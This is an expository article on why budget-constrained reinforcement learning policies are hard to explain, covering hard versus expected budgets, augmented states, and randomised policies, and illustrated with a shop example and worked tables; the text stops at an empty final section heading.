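# Explaining policies learned under a budget: why a constraint makes an agent's choices harder to interpret

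## What a budget-constrained policy is, and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many uses the agent must also stay within a limit, such as a delivery drone's single battery charge, the number of appointments a clinic has in a day, or the acceptable risk of a warehouse robot hitting someone. A budget-constrained policy is a rule for choosing actions that aims to earn as much reward as possible within such a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising fields for such agents, and add the fine-tuning of language models, where developers want helpful answers without harmful ones.

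Explaining a budget-constrained policy means giving a person a true account of why the agent acts as it does. This is already hard when the policy is a large neural network. A budget makes it harder, because an action that makes no sense given the agent's goal alone can make sense given how much of the budget is left.

### The model without a budget

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which proceeds in steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which contains everything that affects what can happen next, and it picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. One run from start to finish is an episode. A policy, usually written π, assigns to every state either an action or a set of probabilities for choosing among several actions. *Shields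 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as inferring its policy over many episodes. The result is usually a policy that maximises expected reward, which is the total reward averaged over the possible random outcomes.

A plain MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In principle, then, we can explain why the agent took an action by saying that, of all the actions available in that state, it leads to the highest expected reward from there on. That expected reward is the action's Q-value, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the expected return from taking the action and following the policy afterwards. The network that estimates Q-values may be opaque, but we know what form the explanation should take.

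### Adding the budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function, which gives the amount of the limited resource or of risk that each action uses up, and a budget *d*. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) sets out the whole model as a tuple $(S, A, p, R, C, \gamma, d)$: states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, costs, a discount factor that makes later amounts count for less, and the limit. Without discounting, the agent's problem over an episode of $T$ steps is

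$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Reward and cost are counted separately. A policy that exceeds the budget is ruled out, not just penalized, however much reward it collects.

Note the expectation sign on the cost side, which makes the limit a statement about averages. Under this expected budget a single episode may cost more than *d* as long as other episodes cost less. A hard budget allows no such averaging. It requires the total to stay within *d* with probability 1:

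$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t) \le d\right] = 1.$$

A hard budget is stricter than the conventional limit on the average, as *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. Every policy that keeps a hard budget also keeps an expected budget of the same size, but a policy can keep the expected budget and still exceed the hard one on some runs.

A limit on each step, by contrast, involves no running total. Speed limits work this way, since driving slowly all morning doesn't entitle a driver to speed in the afternoon. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limits over the whole episode for quantities such as total energy consumption, and limits on every step for avoiding accidents and damage. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an intermediate kind of limit, on the probability that the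 total cost passes a threshold. This would let an operator allow, say, one episode in a hundred to go over budget.

Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations, and observe that those that guarantee safety usually yield more safety and less reward. Most research has been on budgets that only need to hold on average. Their table of representative algorithms lists more than twenty works on the expected budget and only two on the hard budget. This matters for explanation because a person who hears that an agent "has a budget" will probably picture a hard one, while the agent may well be allowed to overspend occasionally.

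### Two customers and one unit of stock

A small example makes the differences exact. Two customers come to a shop, one after the other. Each is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, independently of the other, and the agent learns a customer's value only when the customer arrives. It can serve the customer, which uses 1 unit of stock, or refuse, which uses no stock and earns nothing.

With no budget the agent serves everyone. Each customer brings 7 on average, so the expected reward is 14 and the cost is 2. This policy is the unconstrained counterpart of the ones that follow. A budget of 2 would leave it as it is. A budget of 1 is a binding constraint, meaning that its removal would allow a higher reward. (A limit of 1 on each single step, on the other hand, would change nothing, since no customer ever costs more than that.)

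Now suppose the agent has a hard budget of 1 unit. We can find its best policy by working backwards. At the second step there is nothing left to save for, so if the agent still has the unit, it serves whoever comes and earns 7 on average. Keeping the unit at the first step is therefore worth 7, so the agent serves a customer worth 10 and refuses one worth 4. It earns 10 half the time and an average of 7 the other half, for an overall average of 8.5.

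With an expected budget of 1, the best policy is to serve the 10s and refuse the 4s at both steps. On average, one of the two customers is worth 10, so the expected cost is exactly 1 and the expected reward is 10. No policy can do better, because each unit of cost earns at most 10. This budget happens to equal the average number of 10s; with a different budget, the agent may have to make some choices at random. The table lists the four possible episodes, each with probability 1/4.

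| Values of the two customers | No budget | Hard budget of 1 | Expected budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | serves both, earns 20 | serves the first, earns 10 | serves both, earns 20 |
| 10, then 4 | serves both, earns 14 | serves the first, earns 10 | serves the first, earns 10 |
| 4, then 10 | serves both, earns 14 | serves the second, earns 10 | serves the second, earns 10 |
| 4, then 4 | serves both, earns 8 | serves the second, earns 4 | serves neither, earns 0 |
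| Average reward | 14 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Average cost | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both constrained agents spend 1 unit on average. The agent with the expected budget earns 1.5 more because it can shift spending from episodes with two poor customers to episodes with two good ones, but this means it overspends in a quarter of all episodes. When exactly one customer is worth 10, the two constrained agents act identically, so an observer who saw only those episodes could not tell which kind of budget applied.

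### How agents learn to stay within a budget

The policies above can be worked out by arithmetic, but in a realistic task nobody can list all the episodes, so the agent has to find its policy through training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers many techniques for this, including Lagrangian relaxation, constrained policy optimisation, shields, action masks and methods from control theory. For explaining the policy, the most important difference between them is where the budget is represented after training: in a penalty for using it, in the agent's input, or in a separate component.

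The training algorithm multiplies the cost by a number, λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and maximises the difference. It raises λ while the agent exceeds its budget and lowers λ while budget goes unused. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the expected budget partly to this method. Cost adds up over an episode as reward does, so if both are discounted equally, ordinary algorithms can handle the penalised total. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other algorithms that change the objective or the update step and need no multiplier. Many algorithms for the expected budget aim to meet it only once training has converged, so the agent may exceed it along the way. The finished policy need not receive any information about the budget, so a person who inspects its inputs may find no trace of λ, even though λ shaped the policy during training.

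A natural way to handle a hard budget is to include the remaining budget in the state, starting at *d* and subtracting the cost of each action. Wachi and colleagues prove that the total cost stays within *d* if and only if no action costs more than the budget that remains (with discounting, the remaining budget must also be rescaled at each step). The limit on the whole episode thus becomes a limit on every step, with a threshold that changes from step to step. In the shop, the augmented state would consist of the step, the customer's value and the number of units in stock, and the policy could treat a customer worth 4 differently depending on the stock. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that some methods also use the accumulated cost to reshape the agent's objective.

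Finally, an operator can block actions from outside. A shield is a system that restricts what the agent can do, both during learning and at test time; *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents it as a form of runtime enforcement with provable guarantees. An action mask similarly removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. In the shop, a mask would remove "serve" as soon as the stock ran out. With that mask, the agent could follow a crude policy of serving a 10 at the first step and anyone at the second, and the shop would still behave exactly as in the hard-budget column of the table. But an explanation of the agent's policy alone would not account for the customers the mask turned away.

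### What counts as an explanation

People can ask about one action ("why did the agent refuse this customer?") or about the whole policy ("whom does it serve?"). Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, adds a middle level, the explanation of a particular sequence of actions. He finds 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. He suspects that this imbalance reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where an explanation concerns either one output or the entire model. The gap is unfortunate for agents with a budget, because whatever an agent uses at one step is unavailable later, and a sequence of decisions shows this more directly than a single decision or a general description of the policy.

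Explanations also differ in where they come from. A person can read an intrinsic explanation directly from the policy, because the policy is a short list of rules, a small decision tree or an equation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which can be used even if the policy is opaque. One post-hoc approach trains a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy; in Saulières's count, half of the surrogates for policies (17 of 34) are decision trees. For single actions, one large family of methods estimates which features of the state influenced the choice. Another describes the outcome that the agent can expect, for instance by splitting the expected reward into types to show which type was decisive.

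Whether the explanation is true matters more than either distinction. Saulières relays two useful terms: fidelity, the extent to which an explanation matches how the model decides, and persuasibility, the extent to which it satisfies the user. Researchers usually measure fidelity as the share of decisions on which the explanation, or the simpler model, agrees with the policy.

Most people would find the statement "the agent serves valuable customers and turns away low-value ones" convincing. It is correct every time for the agent with the expected budget, but for the agent with the hard budget it is correct in only 6 of the 8 decisions in the table, a fidelity of 75%. Both errors occur at the second step, where the agent refuses a customer worth 10 because the stock is gone, or serves one worth 4 because nobody better can come. In both cases the remaining stock determines the decision, and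 that is the part a person most needs to hear about.

Perfect agreement is not enough either. The same statement describes the expected-budget agent perfectly but never mentions a budget. Anyone relying on it would predict that the agent will keep refusing 4s after the owner doubles the budget, but the best policy would then be to serve everyone. A high fidelity score is therefore good evidence of what the agent will do under the present budget, but weak evidence of why it does so.

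Little is known about how well existing methods work for people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 include a user study, and only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

Saulières's classification has no category for constrained agents. This alone proves little, since he sorts methods by what they explain and how, not by type of task. The absence of the CMDP from his outline of the field's basic models is more telling, because that outline goes beyond the plain MDP to tasks with hidden information and tasks with several agents. The closest work he covers comes from the neighbouring field of explainable planning, where Sukkerd and colleagues (2018, 2020) explain an optimal policy by comparing its results on several objectives with those of alternative policies. He also suggests, as a direction for future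 work, that researchers check learned policies for the use of actions that a user considers dangerous or costly.

His selection of papers ends in 2024, and there has been some progress since. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses decision trees to explain a shield. In *SafeRL-Lite*, Mishra, Vi and colleagues (2025) combine constraint enforcement with two general-purpose tools: SHAP values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs, and saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that mattered most. They demonstrate this on constrained versions of CartPole, a toy task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

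Explanation methods for ordinary agents should also work for a hard-budget agent whose state includes the remaining budget, because its task is then an ordinary MDP. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that never receives the remaining budget as an input, or to expected budgets. In the episode with two customers worth 4, for example, the expected-budget agent refuses both and spends nothing. Nothing in that episode explains the second refusal, which happens because the agent spends 2 in other episodes.

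### Two reasons for a refusal

Suppose the agent with the hard budget turns away a customer worth 4. If this is the second customer, and the first was worth 10 and took the only unit, then serving is an infeasible action, meaning the agent cannot take it without breaking the limit. If this is the first customer and the unit is still available, the agent could serve but doesn't, because the sale would use up a unit worth 7 at the next step, which is the opportunity cost of the sale.

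In both refusals, an observer sees a customer worth 4 arrive and leave with nothing. The unconstrained policy would have served the customer in both cases, so comparing the agent with it shows that the budget was responsible but not how. The refusals differ in what would have changed the outcome. At the first step the agent would have served a customer worth 8, whereas with the stock gone it would have refused even one worth 1,000.

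The agent with the expected budget never runs out of stock, because its limit doesn't rule out any particular sale in any one episode. It refuses sales only because of opportunity cost, since saving a unit lets it serve a second good customer in another episode. A customer refused because stock ran out should therefore be told "there was nothing left", and a customer refused because of opportunity cost should be told "we were keeping it for someone who is worth more". Only the second explanation gives the customer a decision to dispute.

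## The remaining budget as a hidden input to each decision

In the shop example, an agent with a hard budget can serve a second customer worth 10 in one episode and refuse one worth the same in another, because its remaining stock differs. The remaining budget acts as an input to every decision, even when an observer doesn't include it in the state.

### One state, two right actions

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, isolate the problem in a very small task. They study settings where the episode ends if the agent overruns a limited resource, such as a game character's energy or a robot's single battery charge. In their example, the agent has a budget of 0.5. Its first move uses a random amount of the budget but always leads to the same state. There it chooses between an action that uses none of the budget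 and earns a reward of 0.5, and an action that uses 0.5 and earns 1.

Suppose the opening move costs either nothing or 0.5, with equal probability. (The paper prints the higher cost as 1, which would exceed the budget and end the episode before the choice; 0.5 keeps the example's point.) If the move cost nothing, the agent has enough budget left for the better action and should take it. If the move cost 0.5, no budget is left and the agent should take the free action. This policy earns 0.75 on average.

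A policy that maps states to actions has to treat both cases alike. It can be certain of staying within the budget only if it always takes the free action, which earns 0.5. Always taking the costly action also earns 0.5 on average, because it earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, when overspending ends the episode before the reward arrives. Every random mixture of the two actions has the same average. More training cannot raise this average, because the state doesn't include the remaining budget.

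We can measure the same gap in the shop. An agent that receives the step and the customer's value, but not the stock, can stay within a hard budget of 1 only by selling at one of the two steps and never at the other. If it sold to some customers at each step, some episodes would contain two sales. Its best policy is to sell to every customer at a single step, which earns 7 on average, while an agent that also receives the stock earns 8.5.

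McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that policies that ignore the history of costs are in general suboptimal. They also prove that policies based on the current state alone can be arbitrarily bad, even in a task with one state, two actions and two steps. Such a policy must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit. Their constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment of every episode, which is exactly a hard budget when costs are never negative. The constraint also covers a car that can refuel, with refuelling modelled as a negative cost.

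### Turning the history of costs into an ordinary state

Fortunately the agent doesn't need to remember everything it has spent and when. McMahan and Zhu show that the running total is enough. If two histories lead to the same state at the same step with the same total, they leave the agent with the same options and the same prospects. This allows a repair in four steps:

1. Pair the starting state with a total of 0.
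2. For each pair of state and total, allow an action only if every cost it could incur would keep the total within the budget.
3. For each allowed action, add every pair of next state and new total that could result, and continue to the end of the episode.
4. Solve the resulting task, with the rewards unchanged, by any ordinary reinforcement learning or planning method.

When the agent runs, it adds each cost to its total and looks up the action for the current pair. (Tracking the total spent is equivalent to tracking the remaining budget, since the two always add up to the original budget.)

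In the shop, the first step has two situations, a customer worth 10 and a customer worth 4, both with nothing yet spent. The second step has four, because the total spent may be 0 or 1 for either customer. When the total is 1, the check removes "serve" from the options. Working backwards through these six situations gives the hard-budget policy from the previous section.

The check looks only one step ahead, so it can allow an action that later leaves the agent with no allowed actions. The solver avoids these dead ends by assigning them a value of minus infinity. They never arise if an action that uses none of the budget is always available, as refusing is in the shop.

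Adding the remaining budget to the state turns the task back into an ordinary MDP, so the usual explanation by highest expected reward applies again. The policy also doesn't need to be random. For every randomised policy that keeps within the budget, McMahan and Zhu find a deterministic one that uses no more of it and gets at least as much reward. This isn't guaranteed when the constraint only limits an average.

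### How much budget an action needs

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a number for how close an action was to being possible. In its setting, each move causes either one unit of damage or none, and an episode may contain at most a fixed number of units, Δ. The paper illustrates the hidden input with an agent that can go left, which earns reward and causes damage, or right, which ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the visible state and must never exceed the limit has to go right immediately, which gives the lowest return.

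For a state $s$ and an action $a$, they define the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of finishing within the limit, as long as it acts carefully afterwards. This number satisfies

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\left[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\right].$$

The maximum covers every next state $s'$ reachable with positive probability, and $\mathbf{1}_d$ equals 1 if the move to that state can cause damage and 0 otherwise. We assume that chance produces the worst outcome and that the agent makes the best choices afterward. An action is safe exactly when its minimal budget is no larger than the remaining budget.

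For example, suppose a robot passes through three rooms in order and then leaves the building. It can cross each room slowly or fast, and every bump counts as one unit of damage. In rooms 1 and 3, it can bump into something only if it moves fast. Room 2 is cluttered, so the robot may bump into something at either speed. The robot needs no budget once it is outside, so we can work back from the exit.

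| Room | Minimal budget for crossing slowly | Minimal budget for crossing fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

In each sum, the first number is the damage the robot may suffer in this room and the second is the smallest budget it will need from the next room on.

If the robot is now limited to one bump, it must still go slowly in room 1, even with its whole budget left, because it may need that bump in room 2. In room 3 it may go fast only if it crossed room 2 without a bump, although room 3 looks the same either way.

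Castellano and colleagues compute the minimal budgets by setting every entry to 0 and applying the recursion until no entry changes, which takes two passes here. The starting point matters because adding the same constant to every entry of a solution produces another solution, and only the smallest solution is correct.

The result can be given as an explanation, such as "crossing fast from here could cause two bumps, and the robot is allowed only one". This remains true however the robot learned its policy, because the minimal budget depends on what can happen in the task and not on the rewards. But a one-in-a-million bump counts as much toward the minimal budget as a near-certain one, so a person who hears only that number may think an action is far more dangerous than it is.

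The minimal budget also cannot explain a refusal that comes from opportunity cost. In the shop, a sale has a minimal budget of 1 at either step, so the agent could safely serve a first customer worth 4, but it refuses.

### What the counter does to an explanation

Feature-importance methods, such as SHAP values and saliency maps, cannot assign importance to a quantity that isn't among the inputs they examine. The remaining budget may well be missing from those inputs. A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, can hold the budget in memory. If a mask or shield enforces the limit, the remaining budget may be tracked only in that mask or shield.

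The shop's agent refuses a second customer worth 10 because the stock is gone. It would still refuse if the customer were worth 4, or if the customer came first and the stock were still gone, so a map that tests one visible input at a time is blank. When the unit is still there, the agent serves the second customer worth 10, and neither change alters that action. This map is also blank, so the two maps are identical even though the agent took opposite actions.

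A hidden budget can also make a deterministic agent look random. Across the four possible episodes, the agent serves half of the second customers worth 10 and half of those worth 4. A surrogate model that receives only the step and the value can therefore be right at most half the time at the second step. No such model, however complex, can exceed the 75% fidelity of "serves valuable customers and turns away low-value ones". If the model also receives the stock, a very short description reaches 100%, which is why logical rules for such an agent need a predicate about the budget.

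Making the budget visible has a price, because the explanation now has many more situations to cover. Chen and colleagues put the size of the augmented state space at

$$S\cdot(Bm)^d,$$

where $S$ is the number of ordinary states, $d$ is the number of limited resources, $B$ is the largest budget, and all costs are multiples of $1/m$. A task with 1,000 ordinary states and 20 budget levels has 20,000 situations if it limits one resource, 400,000 if it limits two, and 8 million if it limits three. Finer costs add to the problem. For an episode of $H$ steps, with costs stored to $k$ bits of precision, McMahan and Zhu bound the number of distinct totals by $H^d 2^{(k+1)d}$. Each extra bit doubles this bound for one resource and quadruples it for two. When they ran their exact method on a task with just one state, two actions and 15 steps, it took around a minute.

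The growth affects learning much less than it affects description. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the remaining budget doesn't change how the rest of the world behaves, and each action simply reduces the budget by the amount it uses. An agent can therefore reuse what it learns at one budget level at all the others, and the bound on the reward it loses while learning grows only logarithmically with the number of levels. The time needed to compute the policy still grows exponentially with the number of resources. Similarly, a person can explain how the budget changes in one sentence, but may need a very long table to describe fully what the agent does at every level.

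Thresholds such as "with at least 5 units left, the agent does this" can shorten the table when it records which actions are safe, since Castellano and colleagues show that an action that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one. They can fail when the table records which action the agent chooses, because the best choice can change and then change back as the budget grows. Suppose the shop knows that its first customer will pay 3 for one unit and its second will pay 5 for two units. With 1 unit in stock, it should sell to the first customer. With 2, it should refuse the first and wait for the second. With 3, it should sell to both customers.

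The best action can also change with an arbitrarily small difference in budget. Chen and colleagues describe an agent with $b$ left that must choose between actions that use $b-\epsilon$, $b$ and $b+\epsilon$ of the budget and give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. It should take the middle action, but with $\epsilon$ more it should take the third, and with $\epsilon$ less only the first is within budget. So even a fine-grained description of the policy can be wrong if it merges neighbouring budget levels.

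One remedy is to round the agent's own counter. McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a multiple of a chosen unit, which greatly reduces the number of levels. With an error setting of 10%, this solved 100-step tasks in about 2 seconds, but the agent may exceed its budget by up to 10%. A designer can prevent this by running the same method with a slightly smaller budget. Doing so can lose a lot of reward in the worst case, but it lost little in their tests. Because the agent acts on the rounded levels, a table of those levels describes it exactly. If only the explanation uses rounded levels, the table is not guaranteed to match what the agent does.

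### When the exact remainder is the wrong number

The limits discussed so far have been hard ones. Many systems have an expected budget instead, and an exact count of what is left can then fail. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) studies this problem in offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed record of past behaviour without trial and error. One of its tasks is steering ships through the Singapore Strait, where letting an agent learn from collisions would be unacceptable.

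Their agent receives a budget number $\delta$ along with the ordinary state. Write $Q^*_C(s,a)$ for the lowest expected cost, from now on, that the agent can achieve after taking action $a$. The agent may take only the actions in the set

$$A(s,\delta)=\{a : Q^*_C(s,a)\le\delta\},$$

which we can call a budget-conditioned safety set. The larger the number, the more actions the set contains.

Exact tracking can leave an agent with no permitted action even when its average cost is within budget. Suppose the agent has an expected budget of 1 and a free action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. It can finish at no cost from the good state but must spend at least 2 from the bad one. The lowest expected cost is therefore 1, which is exactly on budget, so the action is in the safety set. Because the action is free, the counter stays at 1. If the agent lands in the bad state,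 it needs at least 2 to continue, so the safety set is empty.

Brahmanage and Kumar replace the exact remainder with a number that they update by the rule

$$\delta' = V^*_C(s') + \frac{\delta-Q^*_C(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $V^*_C(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the state the agent reached, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The fraction is the slack, the part of the old number that the agent didn't need. The new number is the slack plus the lowest expected cost from the new state. In the example the slack is 0, so (without discounting) the number becomes 0 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, and its average is still 1. The initial number likewise depends on the starting state. They prove that an agent that always stays within its safety sets meets the expected budget, although the sets may exclude some policies that would meet it.

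Exact counting still works under a hard budget. If that budget were 1, the agent could not take the free action, because the worst outcome requires 2.

The new number is harder to explain than a remainder. In the bad state it rose from 1 to 2 although the agent got no budget back, so telling a user that "the agent has 2 units left" would be false. The number is an allowance that depends on the agent's luck and on how much the current state requires, and it is offset by outcomes in other episodes that use less. A feature-importance map could correctly attribute a decision entirely to this input and still mislead anyone who reads its label as "remaining budget".

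During training, Brahmanage and Kumar attach randomly drawn budgets to each recorded move, so one policy learns to act under many budgets. This is useful for explanation because we can ask what the agent would do in the same state with a larger budget, without training another agent. The evidence that this policy works is fairly good. In a small grid world where they could compute the true optimum, their agent matched it when movement was predictable and earned slightly less reward when movement was random. Across three groups of benchmark tasks, 38 in total, its average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. These tests measured reward and cost, not whether people could predict the agent's behavior from its budget.

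### Language-model agents that read their budget

For an agent built on a language model, the designer can augment the state by writing the budget into the text the agent reads, which a person can read too. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work over many turns. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the agent fulfils requests by writing Python code. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid described in words. The budget limits the number of turns, calls to the apps' programming interfaces (APIs), or tokens, the pieces of text the model generates. At every turn the agent reads its total and remaining budget in ordinary language, and the system then subtracts what the turn used.

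The experiments used two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each policy handled one environment and one kind of resource, but a range of budget values. The main comparison was between ways of penalising overspending. Most of these methods let the agent exceed its budget during training and lowered its reward afterwards, so the agent could read the budget figure in the text but was not forced to stay within it.

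Telling the models their budget had little effect by itself. Before this training, they received the same budget text, but with 36 turns available the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Another version, trained only on task success, was also given its budget at every turn, but it used about the same amount whatever the budget was. An input can therefore be visible to an agent and have almost no influence on what it does.

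After training with a penalty, the agents generally used more turns and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. The policies from three of the training methods also learned to make more API calls per turn when the budget was smaller, with about 1.9 under a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 under a budget of 32. The version trained on success alone made about one call per turn whatever the budget.

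The improvement extended to budgets not used in training. Training used six values for each AppWorld resource. For turns and API calls, Lamb and colleagues also tested values between and beyond those six, and the better policies kept their advantage in both success within budget and compliance. On a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success within budget kept rising past 29 turns, the largest budget in its training. This is good evidence that the agents learned to respond to the size of the budget and did not just memorise a separate habit for each of the six values. Still, no training method produced an agent that always stayed within its budget.

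API calls were an exception to the general pattern. When calls were limited, the number an agent made rose sharply with task difficulty and changed comparatively little with the stated budget. If such an agent wrote that it had made few calls because its budget was tight, we would have reason to doubt it, since an easy task would be the more likely cause.

Language models can produce this kind of statement freely because they write out their reasoning before they act. Lamb and colleagues point to examples in which agents explicitly plan around the budget in their reasoning. The examples show that the agents mention the budget, but the paper's main experiments measure spending and success, not whether the stated reasons follow the budget.

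Such a test would be easy to set up with these agents. An experimenter could stop an agent in the middle of a task, raise or lower the total and the remaining budget in the text by the same amount, and change nothing else. Repeating this many times at each value would separate the effect of the budget from the model's ordinary randomness. If the action changes with the budget but the stated reasons still don't include it, the explanation omits a cause. The explanation includes a false cause if a tight budget starts to appear among the reasons while the action stays the same, since the budget then had no effect on the choice.

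## When the limit holds only on average: randomised choices and states that depend on each other

An agent with an expected budget may have to choose at random to earn as much as possible, whereas an agent with a hard budget never has to if it can see how much it has left. Suppose the shop's owner raises the expected budget from 1 to 1.2. Serving every customer worth 10 still uses 1 unit on average, which leaves 0.2 for customers worth 4. One such customer arrives per episode on average, so the agent can serve each of them with probability 0.2. This policy earns 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 per episode on average, and no policy can earn more.

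A deterministic policy that depends only on the step and the customer's value can't use the extra 0.2. It has to serve either all first customers worth 4 or none of them, and serving them all would use another 0.5. The same is true at the second step, so the best such policy refuses every customer worth 4 and earns 10.

Suppose the shop's first customer is worth 4 on both Monday and Tuesday, and the agent serves one and refuses the other. Nothing about the customers explains this difference. They were worth the same, arrived at the same step, and met an agent with the same information and budget. Only the agent's random number differed. We can explain only how often the agent serves such customers, because serving the customers worth 10 leaves 0.2 units of the budget, and there is one customer worth 4 per episode to spend it on.

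This also limits how well a simpler model can imitate the agent. A deterministic surrogate can reach at most 90% fidelity, which it does by predicting that the agent refuses every 4. Under the hard budget, adding the stock as an input closed such a gap, but here no extra fact about the shop would close it.

### Why one constraint calls for one random choice

The standard way of solving such problems shows how much randomness the agent needs. Instead of asking which action the policy takes in each state, it asks how often each action happens. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ (with discounting, later visits count for less). Together these numbers are the policy's occupancy measure. The average reward and the average cost are both weighted sums of them, so we can find the best policy with a linear program, which Dolgov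 and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, set out in essentially this form:

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a} x(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)=\alpha(s')\quad\text{for every state } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d.$$

Here $\alpha(s')$ is the probability that the episode starts in $s'$. The middle line is bookkeeping: the agent must act in a state exactly as often as it starts there or arrives there from elsewhere. The last line is the expected budget. Once we have the solution, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is that action's share of the visits:

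$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

A budget can lead to random choices because it adds a constraint to the linear program. A linear program that has an optimal solution always has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Without the budget, there is one constraint per state. If the agent visits every state, each state needs a non-zero variable for at least one action, so each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. The budget's extra constraint allows one more non-zero variable. If the solution uses it, two actions have non-zero variables in one state, and the agent has to choose between them at random. With $K$ budgets, there can be $K$ extra non-zero variables, which may fall in $K$ different states.

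The shop has four states: a first customer worth 10 or 4, and a second customer worth 10 or 4. With one budget, an optimal solution needs at most five non-zero entries. One such solution serves every customer worth 10, refuses every second customer worth 4, and serves a first customer worth 4 with probability 0.4. This uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units on customers worth 4 and again earns 10.8.

We can also see this policy as a point between two deterministic ones. Serving only the 10s uses 1 unit of the budget and earns 10, while also serving first customers worth 4 uses 1.5 units and earns 12. A budget of 1.2 is 40% of the way from 1 to 1.5, and serving those customers with a 40% chance earns 40% of the extra 2. If the budget equals the amount one of the two policies uses, the agent needs no randomness. But there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a binding budget set without reference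 to the amounts they use will usually fall between two of them.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, credit the bound for one constraint to Feinberg and Shwartz. The bound holds only if the starting state is fixed and reward and cost are discounted equally. When the two discount factors differ and both are below 1, the best policy may have to change over time, choosing randomly in its early steps and deterministically after some point.

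The bound helps with explanation. A policy for 1,000 states under three expected budgets needs to randomise in at most three states, so we can say exactly what the agent will do in the other 997. However, those three may be the states the agent visits most. The bound also guarantees only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it. For example, the policy that serves each 4 with probability 0.2 randomises in two states and earns just as much.

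### Different lotteries with the same average

Infinitely many policies tie at a budget of 1.2. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of serving a 4 at the first and second steps. Any pair that adds up to 0.4 uses 1.2 units of budget and earns 10.8 on average. These policies can tie because, at a price of 4 per unit, serving a 4 is worth as much as refusing it.

The agent can also draw its random number once, before the first customer arrives. With probability 0.2 it serves everyone that day, and otherwise it serves only the 10s. The average cost is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the average reward is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, prove a general result of this kind for tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of several independent processes to advance. A priority rule ranks all the states of all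 the processes in advance, and the agent always advances the process whose current state ranks highest. With $W$ constraints linking the processes, an optimal policy picks one of $W+1$ priority rules at random at the start and follows it to the end.

The policies in the table all have the same average reward and cost, but they treat two customers worth 4 in the same episode very differently.

| When both customers are worth 4, the agent serves | Probability 0.2 at each step | Probability 0.4 at the first step only | One draw at the start |
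|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| exactly one | 32% | 40% | 0% |
| neither | 64% | 60% | 80% |

If the agent draws once at the start of the day to decide which rule to follow, it never serves one customer worth 4 and refuses another on the same day. Anyone who knows the result of the draw can predict every decision that day. If the agent instead randomises only at the first step, it always refuses a second customer worth 4. "We never serve a 4 at the second step" would then be a true explanation, but randomising only at the second step would have earned just as much, so the budget doesn't justify treating second customers worse. Since these policies earn the same reward, a designer can choose whichever is easiest to explain or fairest to customers.

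### Decisions that depend on what didn't happen

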